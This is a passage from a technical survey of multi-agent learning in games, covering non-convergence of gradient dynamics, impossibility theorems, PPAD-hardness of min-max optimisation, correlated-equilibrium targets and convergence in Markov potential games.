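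The players may still never reach the equilibrium. Suppose that some eigenvalues of J at the equilibrium have positive real parts and the rest have negative real parts. If the players use policy gradient with small enough steps and start at random, however close to the equilibrium, they miss it with probability 1. Mazumdar and colleagues prove the same for noisy gradients in their general 2018 paper, as long as the noise pushes in every direction.

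To see how common this is, the linear-quadratic study sampled games with two players and a two-dimensional state, so each player learns two numbers. It varied three parameters of the second player: r, the cost of its control effort; q, the cost it attaches to one component of the state; and b, the effect of its control on the other component. For each setting, the study drew 1,000 matrices M with all four entries sampled uniformly between 0 and 1, computed an equilibrium for each with an iterative solver, and checked the eigenvalues of J numerically.

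Between 0% and 25% of the games, depending on the setting, had an equilibrium that policy gradient avoids. With b = 0, the share was at least 5% for every q and r, and it was highest near r = 0.35 with q = 0.01. The paper also reports finding no such game when b ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1. That seems inconsistent with the 5% minimum, because the range includes b = 0. The shares also depend on how M was drawn, and they cover only the one equilibrium that the solver found in each game. A linear-quadratic game may have other equilibria that do attract policy gradient.

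In two of the sampled games, policy gradient started within 0.25 of the equilibrium, with step size 0.05, moved away and ended on a cycle. Different starting points led to the same cycle. In one of the games, the eigenvalues of J were −10.9, −2.0, 0.06 and 0.21. Smaller steps would not remove the cycle, because the continuous-time dynamics they approximate also cycle. In matching pennies, averaging the strategies over a cycle gives the equilibrium, but in these games the averaged strategies ended up elsewhere.

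### Learners who do not know they have opponents

*Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Chu, Gao and Zhang, 2026) studies the same family of games with a different learning rule. Each player sees only the common state and its own controls. The player fits a one-player model to its latest data by least squares, computes the best controller for that model, and uses it, with a little random exploration, for a longer period before fitting again. The model is wrong because it leaves out the opponents, but the estimated coefficients absorb their current strategies, so each update is approximately a best reply to those strategies.

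If a round of best replies always shrinks the distance to an equilibrium by a constant factor, and the state stays stable under all allowed strategies, the players converge with probability 1 to that equilibrium, which is then the only one. Chu and colleagues separately test the case of a unique but unstable equilibrium and the case of several stable equilibria.

Their unstable case is a market of four firms in which the price adjusts gradually to output. Their numerical analysis suggests a single equilibrium, near which each round of best replies multiplies some deviations from it by 1.116. All 200 simulated runs ended up alternating between two profiles, each the best reply to the other.

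Extending the two-firm market from the first section to four firms shows the mechanism. Each firm produces 2.4 in equilibrium. If all firms produce 0, each one's best reply is 6, and if all produce 6, each one's best reply is 0, so firms that start at either output and best-reply simultaneously cycle between the two. Gradient learning with small steps converges from any starting point because the game is still strongly monotone. Whether a unique equilibrium is stable therefore depends on the learning rule as well as the game.

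One test uses a two-player game with two equilibria, both stable under best replies. Of 100 runs from random initial guesses, 24 reached one equilibrium, 5 reached the other, 36 kept oscillating, and in 35 the state grew without bound. These last 35 runs are weak evidence about the effect of having several equilibria, because the system is unstable unless the players control it. In a separate test with the same kind of instability but a single, globally stable equilibrium, the state grew without bound in 52% of runs and all the others converged.

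The 36 oscillating runs are more surprising, since both equilibria are attracting. Simultaneous replies probably explain them. In the Stag Hunt, if one hunter plays stag and the other hare, and both best-reply at once, they swap actions forever. Two controllers can get stuck in the same way when each plays its part of a different equilibrium.

### Attracting points that are not equilibria

One of these problems doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where Mazumdar and colleagues prove in the 2018 paper that gradient learning converges to any differential Nash equilibrium it starts close enough to. The players' cross-terms cancel in S, leaving only the curvature of each player's payoff in their own strategy, which is negative at a differential Nash equilibrium.

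The converse fails, and Mazumdar and colleagues give a family of quadratic counterexamples. In one of them, player 1 picks x to minimise f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2 and player 2 picks y to maximise it. Both gradients are zero at (0, 0), but if x stays at 0, player 2 earns y²/2, so y = 0 is its worst choice. Learning still converges to this point. Here v = (−2x − 2y, 2x + y), and the eigenvalues of J are −0.5 ± 1.3i. S has the entries −2 and 1 on its diagonal, so it pulls inwards along x and pushes outwards along y. The rotation from A mixes the two directions quickly enough that the net rate is the average of −2 and 1, which is −0.5.

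Researchers disagree about whether such an outcome is a failure. Mazumdar and colleagues regard these points as artefacts of the algorithm, because at least one player could gain by leaving. Letcher and colleagues consider how the other player would respond. If player 2 moves to y = 1, it gains 0.5 at once, but player 1's best reply is x = −1, which leaves player 2 with −0.5. Their definition of a stable point is narrower than attraction, since it forbids S from pushing outwards in any direction, but it also admits points that are not local equilibria. They prefer it to local Nash equilibrium, which includes saddle points of a common payoff that both players would be better off leaving. Their argument is convincing when opponents adapt quickly, but it does not help someone who needs a strategy that is safe against a fixed opponent.

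### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to let the players learn at different speeds. In the example above, speeding player 2 up by a factor r changes the sum of the eigenvalues to r − 2, so the point repels once r exceeds 2. The game has no other stationary point, and play then spirals away without limit. Different speeds can also make learning settle at a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium. In the earlier game with f = −x² + 5xy − y², this happens at (0, 0) as soon as player 2 learns faster than player 1. Someone must choose which player learns fast, and the slowest player limits the overall speed of learning. Letcher and colleagues expect the method to scale badly with the number of players.

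Other remedies use second derivatives. Consensus optimisation, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds a term that reduces ‖v‖, but this term can lead the players to the worst point. For example, if both receive κ(x² + y²)/2, they should move away from (0, 0), where their payoffs are lowest, but they converge there once the term's weight exceeds 1/κ.

Letcher and colleagues' symplectic gradient adjustment avoids this by using only the antisymmetric part:

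x ← x + β(v + λAv).

In a potential game A is zero, so the adjustment has no effect. In matching pennies at (0.6, 0.5), v is (0, −0.4) and Av is (−1.6, 0), which points straight at the equilibrium. In Shapley's game the adjustment makes the equilibrium attract nearby play when λ is above 2/3, whereas extragradient with small steps still moves away from it. Letcher and colleagues also tested the method on a mixture of 16 clusters using a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces samples and another is trained to tell them from real data. Plain gradient learning failed completely, while the adjusted method converged quickly.

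The adjustment takes about two extra backpropagation passes per step. A more serious limitation is that Av depends on how each player's strategy affects the other players' gradients, so a learner who knows only its own payoff cannot compute it. The wrong sign of λ can also draw play towards unstable points. The method also does not distinguish equilibria from other attractors. In the quadratic example with λ = 0.5, the non-equilibrium at (0, 0) attracts more strongly than it does without the adjustment, with eigenvalues −4 and −1.

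### Three impossibility results

Could a cleverer rule converge in every game? Three results limit the possibilities, each for a different class of rules.

Hart and Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's strategy changes may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), they prove that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a unique equilibrium.

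The core of the argument resembles the one for Shapley's game. Take an equilibrium x* in which every player mixes all its actions. A small change in the other players' payoffs can move player i's part of the equilibrium and leave the other parts unchanged. Player i's own payoffs are the same in both games, so its learning rule is too, and its strategy must stay fixed at both equilibria. Player i's strategy therefore stays fixed whenever the others play their parts of x* and its own strategy is close to x*_i. This makes the diagonal blocks of the learning dynamics' Jacobian at x* zero, so the real parts of its eigenvalues sum to zero. With three players and two actions each, there are three eigenvalues, and unless one is zero, at least one has a positive real part and the equilibrium is unstable.

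The theorem does not rule out rules that use the others' payoffs, such as the symplectic adjustment, guarantees in restricted classes such as strictly monotone games, or randomised search. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that Hart and Mas-Colell later found a randomised uncoupled rule that reaches approximate equilibria. A little communication also helps. In Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, agents try out joint strategies at random, and each broadcasts one bit to report whether it is content. All agents can be content at once only at an approximate equilibrium. The method has to search through all joint pure strategies, of which there are over a million for two players with ten states and two actions. It also needs a pure approximate equilibrium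 to exist, and Shapley's game has none at any useful accuracy.

Milionis and colleagues consider learning rules that may depend on all the payoffs but must be continuous and deterministic and depend only on the current strategy profile. They ask for a rule whose chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria. A point is chain recurrent if play can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps, so the condition excludes cycles and near-cycles that rounding errors could turn into cycles. They prove that no such rule exists for a particular two-player game with three actions per player.

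The equilibria of that game form a closed loop inside a four-dimensional set of profiles that has no holes. If the loop were the only recurrent set, it would attract the whole space, and the loop and the space would have the same Conley index, a standard topological invariant. Their indices differ because only the loop has a hole, so the loop cannot be the only recurrent set.

According to the abstract, some starting points do not end up at a Nash equilibrium. This is too strong in the ordinary sense of "end up", as a rule from the same paper shows. Under this rule, play moves straight towards any chosen equilibrium y, at a speed proportional to the total gain the players could make by deviating. Play then stops at the first equilibrium on the way, from every start and in every game. In the game with the loop, however, small disturbances can push play off one equilibrium, from where it travels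 to y and can drift back along the loop. The theorem excludes only convergence that survives such disturbances.

In nondegenerate games, which have finitely many isolated equilibria, the straight-line rule meets the full condition, but it requires computing y first. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, conjecture that no efficiently computable rule can meet this condition in all these games unless P = PPAD, and support the conjecture for three families of rules.

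A companion theorem covers approximate equilibria. It holds for a set of games with positive volume, so it does not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it holds for tolerances up to about 0.09. In the journal version, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) describe it as showing that no dynamics can converge to the set of approximate equilibria. But the condition again requires the set of recurrent points to equal the full set of approximate equilibria. A rule that takes every path to an exact equilibrium has fewer recurrent points, so the theorem does not rule it out.

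*The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2021) shows that a wide class of gradient methods for min-max problems, including extragradient, can converge with probability arbitrarily close to 1 to sets that contain no stationary point. These methods use shrinking steps to average out noise. The correction that extragradient adds is proportional to the step, so it fades as the steps shrink, and the method ends up following the same path as plain gradient learning.

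A small example has player 1 minimising and player 2 maximising

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with a small ε > 0.

The only stationary point is (0, 0), and it repels nearby trajectories. Learning that starts anywhere else approaches a closed curve, close to a circle of radius 1.15, on which v is never zero. These are the equations of the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustained oscillation. Mazumdar and colleagues also list them as the learning dynamics of a two-player game. The three-player counterpart is the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos.

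The result does not apply to games in which every attractor is an equilibrium, such as strictly monotone games, or to steps that stay large. In the example, extragradient with a constant step somewhat above ε converges to (0, 0) from nearby. However, (0, 0) is not a local equilibrium, because y = 0 is a local minimum of player 2's payoff, and the game has no local equilibrium.

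## The difficulty of computing a local equilibrium, and easier targets

Even when gradient learning cycles forever, a first-order stationary point exists if the payoffs are smooth and the strategy sets are bounded and convex. One could therefore give all the payoffs to a single computer and have it search for such a point, instead of having the players learn independently. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this for general games, for reasons related to the cycling.

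### One learner has a record of progress

A single learner with a smooth payoff can easily find a point where the gradient is small. Suppose the payoff lies between 0 and 1 and its gradient changes by at most L = 1 per unit of distance. Away from the boundary, a gradient step of size 1 raises the payoff by at least half the squared length of the gradient. While the gradient is longer than 0.1, each step therefore gains at least 0.005. Since the payoff cannot rise by more than 1 in total, the learner reaches a point with a gradient of length 0.1 or less within 200 steps. For a gradient of length 0.01, the bound is 20,000 steps. These bounds do not depend on the number of strategy dimensions.

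Two opposed learners have no such total to increase. In matching pennies, if both coins start on heads, the second player switches to tails, the first switches to match, the second goes back to heads, and the first matches again. Each move raises the payoff of the player who makes it, but the first player's payoff alternates between −1 and 1, and after four moves both players are back where they began. Because the moves form a closed loop, no function of the strategy profile can increase at every step.

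Daskalakis and colleagues connect this to computation. A hard problem needs a very long path with no shortcut to its end. If a single payoff rose by 0.1 at each of 2^100 steps, it would rise by more than 10^29 in total, and its value at any point would show how far along the path that point is. When the players have opposing goals, the same few values can repeat along the whole path, so the function stays small and its values don't help locate the end.

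### What PPAD-hard means

End-of-a-Line is a search problem on a directed graph whose nodes are all the strings of n bits. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes the neighbours of any node. One given node has an arrow out and none in, and the problem is to find another node where a path starts or stops. Such a node exists because the path from the given node cannot return to a node it has already visited, so it must stop somewhere. Following the path works, but for n = 100 it may pass through 10^30 nodes.

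PPAD is the class of problems that one can translate efficiently into End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve End-of-a-Line in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-hard, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game. Cai and colleagues note that the matrix-game result makes finding a local equilibrium PPAD-hard in general, since every local equilibrium of a matrix game is a Nash equilibrium.

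The remaining question was about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player chooses x to minimise f(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. Linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly in matrix games, and similar methods work whenever f is convex in x and concave in y. The hard case is a smooth f that is neither convex in x nor concave in y.

### The trade between tolerance and radius

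In an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium, no player can gain ε or more by moving at most δ. If L = 1, a player whose slope is at most s gains at most sδ + δ²/2 from such a move. For ε = 0.01, small enough slopes therefore guarantee a local equilibrium when δ²/2 < 0.01.

| Radius δ | Slopes that suffice for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | below 0.175 |
| 0.10 | below 0.05 |
| 0.14 | below 0.0014 |
| 0.15 | none, because curvature alone can yield 0.011 |

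A local equilibrium always exists for δ up to √(2ε/L), which is about 0.14 when ε = 0.01 and L = 1. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard once δ reaches √(ε/L), which is 0.10 for the same values. Between these two thresholds, a solution always exists but no efficient general method for finding it is known. The theorem concerns families of problems in which the dimension grows and 1/ε, L and the steepness of f grow polynomially with it. The thresholds therefore show where each result applies, but the theorem does not imply that any single game with ε = 0.01 is hard.

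For ε = 0.01, a solution may not exist when δ is above 0.14. In the pursuit game, with payoffs halved so that each player's curvature is 1, no profile is a solution once δ reaches 0.35. When δ is as large as the strategy set, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard even for a constant ε.

### From coupled to separate constraints

The 2020 theorem proves hardness only for problems with coupled constraints, where the moves available to one player depend on the other's position, for example because x and y must stay close together.

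The hardness proof is much easier when the constraints keep x close to y. Let x maximise and y minimise f(x, y) = ⟨F(x), x − y⟩ for some vector-valued function F. The minimiser moves in the direction F(x). The maximiser moves in the same direction, plus a term linear in x − y, which is negligible when x is near y. Both players therefore follow F and stop only where no allowed move has a positive component along F. Finding such a point means solving a variational inequality, which is PPAD-hard even for linear F.

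Without the constraint, the extra term can be large. Coupling the players' constraints also makes the problem harder. The hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues extends to functions that are concave in y, and those problems can be solved in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε when the constraints are separate. Constraints are separate in most applications. When two neural networks are trained against each other, for instance, the weights of one do not restrict the weights available to the other.

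*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled this case by showing that finding an approximate first-order stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player may choose any point of the hypercube [0, 1]^d.

Hardness proofs for general games usually make one player imitate the other. That fails between opponents, because if one gains by being close, the other gains by getting away. The new proof does without imitation:

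1. It starts from Pure-Circuit, a network of logic gates with feedback loops. The task is to label every node 0, 1 or undecided so that all the gates are respected, and it is PPAD-complete.
2. Both players get a block of variables for every node. The node counts as 1 if the two blocks are far apart and as 0 if they are close.
3. The function f contains one term s·H per node. The factor s is the value that the node's gate should output, given its inputs, and H is a small game between the two blocks of that node. When s is 0 the small game is switched off, and the blocks end up close together, as they should.
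4. A node's blocks also influence the gates that the node feeds into, which disturbs the players' incentives by some unknown amount Δ. The proof therefore makes n copies of each block and adds a term M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² to copy i, with the weights M_i spread evenly from negative to positive. Where M_i is close to −Δ, the disturbance cancels.
5. When s is 1, the small game should drive the blocks apart. A fixed-point argument shows that no suitable H can do this without also having stationary points at which the blocks coincide. Bernasconi and Castiglioni choose H so that any such point solves a linear variational inequality, which is PPAD-hard in its own right.

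Step 4 works because Δ grows only like log n while the range of the weights grows like n. In a badly matched copy, one of the two players gains by closing the gap, whatever the sign of M_i + Δ, so the gap is at most of order 1/|M_i + Δ|. Over all copies, the gaps add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ….

Every approximate stationary point of f thus gives either a valid labelling of the circuit or a solution of the variational inequality. The circuit and the variational inequality are both built from the same End-of-a-Line problem, so either result solves that problem.

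### Results since February 2026

Bernasconi and Castiglioni left open whether a method could succeed with few evaluations of f but a lot of computation between them. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) ruled this out. Any method that can access f only through its value and gradient at chosen points needs a number of evaluations exponential in d, even when ε shrinks only polynomially. This result does not depend on whether P equals PPAD, and it means that no gradient method can have a polynomial guarantee for all smooth min-max problems.

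The functions in these proofs are complicated, which raised the hope that simple ones would be easier. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) proves PPAD-hardness for quadratic f on the hypercube, even if no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. The gradient of such a function is linear, so without boundaries one would only have to solve linear equations. The difficulty is finding which variables are 0, which are 1 and which are in between, and with 100 variables there are about 5 × 10^47 combinations.

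Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues independently reached the quadratic result in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026). They also proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in finite games between two teams of two, where teammates share a payoff but randomise separately.

The complexity class CLS contains the problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist both by a fixed-point argument and by a function that tracks progress. Finding a stationary point of a single smooth function is CLS-complete when running time is measured against the number of digits of accuracy, log(1/ε). *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) proves that min-max problems on the unit square, the smallest case, where each player chooses one number, are at least as hard. It also shows that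 deterministic methods need at least on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so each further digit of accuracy multiplies this minimum by about three.

| Problem, with smooth f | Cost of an approximate stationary point |
|---|---|
| One function, one learner | On the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations |
| Min-max, f concave in y, separate constraints | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Min-max, general f, separate constraints | PPAD-hard; exponentially many evaluations in d |
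| Min-max, quadratic f on the hypercube | PPAD-hard |
| Min-max, one number per player | CLS-hard in log(1/ε); at least order 1/√ε evaluations for deterministic methods |

### What the hardness results imply for typical games

PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. Unless P equals PPAD, no algorithm solves every problem in the class in polynomial time, so no efficiently computable learning rule reaches a stationary point in polynomially many steps in every game. This does not imply that most games are hard, or that any game people care about is. The problems in the February proof are enormous. For a circuit of ten nodes and a ten-dimensional variational inequality, each player has more than 10^37 variables and ε is below 10^−74. The theorem only requires that the number of variables and 1/ε grow polynomially, which they do.

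Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness is a more fundamental reason why generative adversarial networks are difficult to train. That may be right, but a worst-case theorem cannot establish it, and the instability of a learning rule is weak evidence either way. For example, plain gradient learning spirals away from the equilibrium in matching pennies, even though that equilibrium is easy to compute by hand.

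Structure can also remove the difficulty. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm exists under the Minty condition. In low dimensions, grid search is enough for moderate accuracy, and with one number per player it takes on the order of 1/ε² evaluations. The local convergence theorems also still hold because they assume a start near the equilibrium, though finding such a start may be the hard part. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem remains hard when ε stays constant as the dimension grows. PPAD-hardness also arises in mean-field games, which model very large populations.

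### A method that always arrives

STay-ON-the-Ridge (Daskalakis, Golowich, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2023) was the first method guaranteed to reach a local minimax equilibrium, in the first-order sense, for smooth functions that are neither convex nor concave. It settles the strategy variables one after another rather than trying to lower a measure of error. A variable is settled if the slope of its player's objective in that variable is zero, or if the variable is at one end of its range and the slope points outwards.

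The method starts from a corner of the box. To settle a new variable without disturbing the earlier ones, it follows a curve on which the slopes in those variables stay at zero. This curve is the ridge in the method's name, and following it requires second derivatives.

In matching pennies, for example, the method starts at (p, q) = (0, 0). The first player would like to lower p but can't, so p is settled. The second player wants to raise q, so the method raises it to 1/2, where the first player's slope reaches zero. Raising q further would unsettle p, so the method keeps q at 1/2 and raises p until the second player's slope is also zero, which happens at the equilibrium (1/2, 1/2).

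The method also escapes the cycle in the Van der Pol example. If both strategies are restricted to [−2, 2], the method goes from (−2, −2) to (2, −2), then to (2, 0), and ends at (0, 0). But (0, 0) is not a local equilibrium of that game, so the method guarantees only a first-order stationary point.

Each point of the path has one way forward and one way back, so the path cannot cycle by running into itself or returning to its start. In a bounded region it therefore has to end, and it can end only at a solution. This is a continuous form of End-of-a-Line and, as in that problem, the path can be very long. Cai and colleagues describe the guarantee as only asymptotic. A polynomial bound would contradict the theorem on evaluations, because a method that uses second derivatives can instead estimate them from a few more gradients. STay-ON-the-Ridge also needs a single procedure to move each player's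 variables in turn, so it does not model independent learners.

### Correlated targets

One way around the hardness is to settle for a probability distribution over profiles instead of a single profile. Cai and colleagues do this with Φ-equilibria, where Φ is a set of rules for changing a strategy. The empirical distribution of the profiles played over T rounds is an ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium if no player would have gained more than ε per round, on average, by applying a single rule from Φ to every strategy it played while the others' play stayed the same. If Φ consists of the rules "always play x′", one for each x′, this is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

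If the rules for changing a strategy come from a finite list, the changes may be arbitrarily large. Cai and colleagues give an algorithm in which each player weights the rules according to how well they would have done. The player then draws a chain of rules using those weights, applies them in turn to a starting strategy, and plays a strategy chosen at random from the resulting sequence. With 1,000 rules per player, two players and a 1% chance of failure, their bound gives ε = 0.1 after about 78,000 rounds. But the list may have to be very long, since covering ten dimensions with ten values each takes 10^10 fixed alternatives.

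Infinitely many rules are manageable if each moves a strategy by at most δ. Within that distance a smooth payoff differs from a linear one by at most δ²L/2, so players can treat their payoffs as linear, for which simple learning rules have low regret. Two families of local rules suit ordinary gradient learning:

- Projection rules shift every strategy by the same short step and then move it back to the nearest allowed point.
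- Interpolation rules move every strategy a small fraction of the way towards one fixed strategy.

For both projection and interpolation rules, gradient learning by all players reaches tolerance ε + δ²L/2 in O(1/ε²) rounds. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, computing a single profile becomes hard at a total tolerance of 0.01. At that tolerance, if slopes are at most 1 and the strategy sets have diameter 1, about 17,600 rounds suffice for projection rules and 1,600 for interpolation rules. The optimistic gradient method needs O(1/ε^(4/3)) rounds for projection rules.

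The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. When play circles the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player's slope averages zero over a full cycle, so no fixed shift would have helped, even though at every moment some player could gain by moving. In the Stag Hunt, a record of play that is half stag and half hare also meets the condition. The tolerance δ²L/2 also admits a local minimum of a player's own payoff. The guarantee is much stronger in a game with global variational stability. There, a record in which no player gains to first order by moving towards x* must be concentrated at x*, because the players' combined first-order gain from moving towards x* is positive everywhere else.

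Gradient learning can fail under a slightly different rule, in which a shift stops where it first hits the boundary instead of sliding along it. Cai and colleagues construct a sequence of linear payoffs against which the average gain from such a rule stays proportional to δ, however long the player learns.

The problem becomes hard again when ε is much smaller than δ². If the rules include every change of length up to δ, reaching a tolerance of order δ^(2+c), for any fixed c > 0, is NP-hard, even with one player on [0, 1]^d. Adding a single rule to the interpolation family is enough to make it NP-hard. At that accuracy the linear approximation no longer suffices, and the learner must find out whether the payoff curves upwards in some allowed direction. The proof relies on the NP-hardness of finding large cliques in a graph. It uses the Motzkin–Straus theorem, which states that a certain quadratic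 function has maximum 1 − 1/k over a simplex, where k is the size of the graph's largest clique.

### Deviations along a gradient

Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, explains why gradient learning handles some local rules, and extends the list. Take any smooth function h of the joint profile and let the players deviate slightly along its gradient. To first order, their combined gain at x is proportional to ⟨∇h(x), v(x)⟩. With very small steps and no boundary, this is also the rate at which h changes as the players learn. Its average over a time T is therefore

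(h(x at the end) − h(x at the start)) / T,

which goes to zero because h is bounded. So the average first-order gain vanishes for every such h at once. A linear h gives the fixed shifts, and h(x) = −‖x − x′‖²/2 gives the moves towards x′.

A distribution with this property is a first-order coarse correlated equilibrium. Ahunbay proves that projected gradient learning with steps of order 1/√t approaches such an equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√T, for strategy sets such as cubes, simplices and spheres. The constant in this rate depends on how steep h is. The tolerance does not include the floor δ²L/2, because the guarantee bounds only the rate of gain at the start of a deviation, not the gain over a fixed distance.

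All players must use the same step sizes, because otherwise play no longer follows the path along which h was tracked. If only some players do and the rest behave arbitrarily, the guarantee covers functions h that depend only on the strategies of the players who share step sizes.

The result does not cover deviations that are not gradients. In matching pennies, following v a little further would always raise payoffs to first order, but v is not a gradient because it circulates. Ahunbay's stronger notion, the first-order correlated equilibrium, allows any chosen finite set of deviation fields. Computing it requires solving a fixed-point problem at every step, which is tractable when the fields are affine. In matching pennies, a suitable choice of affine fields makes the strategies themselves converge to the equilibrium.

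## Potential and team games: an equilibrium, but not always the best

In a potential game, whenever one player changes strategy, a single function of the strategy profile changes by exactly the amount that player gains. The players therefore increase this function together as they learn, even if none of them knows what it is. The function measures their progress, as the objective does for a single learner. Two opposed learners have no such measure.

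### One function for all players

A function Φ is a potential if, for every player i and every deviation x′_i,

u_i(x′_i; x_−i) − u_i(x) = Φ(x′_i; x_−i) − Φ(x).

The two-firm market has the potential 12(x1 + x2) − x1² − x2² − x1x2. In a team game, where all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential. Congestion games, in which the payoff from using a road or server depends only on how many players use it, always have a potential.

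*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to games with states. A Markov game is a Markov potential game if the same equation holds in every state, with policies in place of strategies and values in place of payoffs. Equivalently, each player's value is Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies.

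A Markov game can have rewards that form a potential game in each state without being a Markov potential game. In a counterexample from the paper, player 1 receives 2 per round in state 0 and player 2 receives 2 per round in state 1, whatever actions they take. Because rewards are constant within each state, they trivially have a potential. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the state changes exactly when their choices differ. In either state, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so they are in effect playing matching pennies over the next state. This game therefore has no deterministic Nash policy. Every Markov potential game has one, because from a maximum of Φ the players can switch one at a time to deterministic best replies without lowering Φ.

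Leonardos and colleagues give two sufficient conditions that are easy to check: all players receive the same reward, or the rewards in every state form a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the next state.

### Why independent learning converges from any start

In a Markov potential game, players who each follow their own policy gradient converge to a Nash policy from any starting point. Leonardos and colleagues argue this in five steps.

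1. The part of player i's value that is not Φ does not depend on player i's policy. The gradient of its value in its own policy therefore equals the gradient of Φ, and the payoff gradient field v is the gradient of one function.
2. When each player moves back to its own nearest allowed policy, the joint policy moves back to the nearest allowed joint policy. Simultaneous independent updates are therefore one projected gradient step on Φ.
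3. As with a single learner, each small enough step raises Φ by at least a constant times the squared length of the update.
4. Since Φ is bounded, the updates cannot all be long, and a short update means that the joint policy is nearly stationary.
5. By gradient dominance, a nearly stationary joint policy is nearly a Nash policy.

The last step requires the starting distribution to give every state positive probability. The players need exact gradients of their own values but no information about Φ or one another's rewards.

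The theorem's constants are large. Suppose two players have two actions each, with ten equally likely starting states, a discount factor of 0.9, a potential of at most 1 and a mismatch coefficient of 10. For an exploitability of 0.1, the theorem prescribes a step size of about 0.00014 and about 6 × 10^11 steps. It guarantees that some iterate meets the target but doesn't identify which one. With exact gradients, the squared lengths of the updates have a finite sum, so the updates shrink to zero and the exploitability tends to zero along the whole sequence of iterates.

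### Comparing the guarantees

Plain policy gradient learns slowly in rarely visited states because the gradient in a state is proportional to how often it is visited. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, drop that factor and move each policy in the direction of the action values. In the earlier one-player game, where 1% of episodes begin in state B, this raises the learning signal in B from 0.04 to 4. Their bound limits the exploitability averaged over all iterations, so at least one iterate must be as good as the average. The bound depends on the number of states only through a mismatch coefficient. They prove last-iterate convergence only for two players with identical rewards, using a different, optimistic method that also works in two-player zero-sum Markov games.

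*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves last-iterate convergence for any number of players but gives no rate. The update multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its advantage and then rescales the probabilities. The proof assumes exact advantages, initial policies that give every action positive probability, and isolated fixed points. The last assumption fails if, for instance, a player has two identical actions in some state.

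In the routing experiment with four agents, plain policy gradient took about 2,000 iterations and natural policy gradient about 50. Both used the same learning rate, which produces updates of very different lengths in the two methods, so the comparison probably overstates the difference.

These results assume either exact gradients or samples collected while the policies stay fixed. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies players who see the state and their own realised costs. They update their policies after every round, but only for the state they are visiting.

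| Result | What converges | Rate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Some iterate is ε-Nash | O(1/ε²) steps; O(1/ε⁶) with samples | Exact own gradients, or own rewards from sampled episodes |
| Ding and colleagues | Average exploitability, so some iterate | O(1/ε²) steps; O(1/ε⁵) samples | Exact action values, or samples if these values are linear in known features |
| Fox and colleagues | The last iterate | None | Exact advantages |
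| Etesami | Average exploitability, with high probability | T^(−1/4) with policies fixed while sampling; T^(−2/15) fully online | Own realised costs |

At the online rate, reducing exploitability tenfold takes about 32 million times as many rounds. Etesami's bounds avoid the mismatch coefficient but add terms that do not shrink with time. One of these terms grows with how much a single player's action influences the next state, so the guarantee is most useful when each player alone has little effect on the state.

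### Games that almost have a potential

In an α-potential game, the change in Φ may differ from the deviating player's gain by up to α. If a profile brings Φ to within ε of its maximum, a deviation can raise Φ by at most ε, so the deviating player gains at most ε + α. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) states this result for games in which players minimise costs.

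Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, note that every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α, and describe the approach as a way around the PPAD-hardness of general games. But the resulting guarantee can be uninformative, as it is in matching pennies. The game has a loop of four moves in which each player who moves gains 2, for a total of 8, while any Φ must return to its starting value. The change in Φ therefore falls short of the mover's gain by 2 per move on average, so α is at least 2. No player can ever gain more than 2, so the guarantee holds at every profile.

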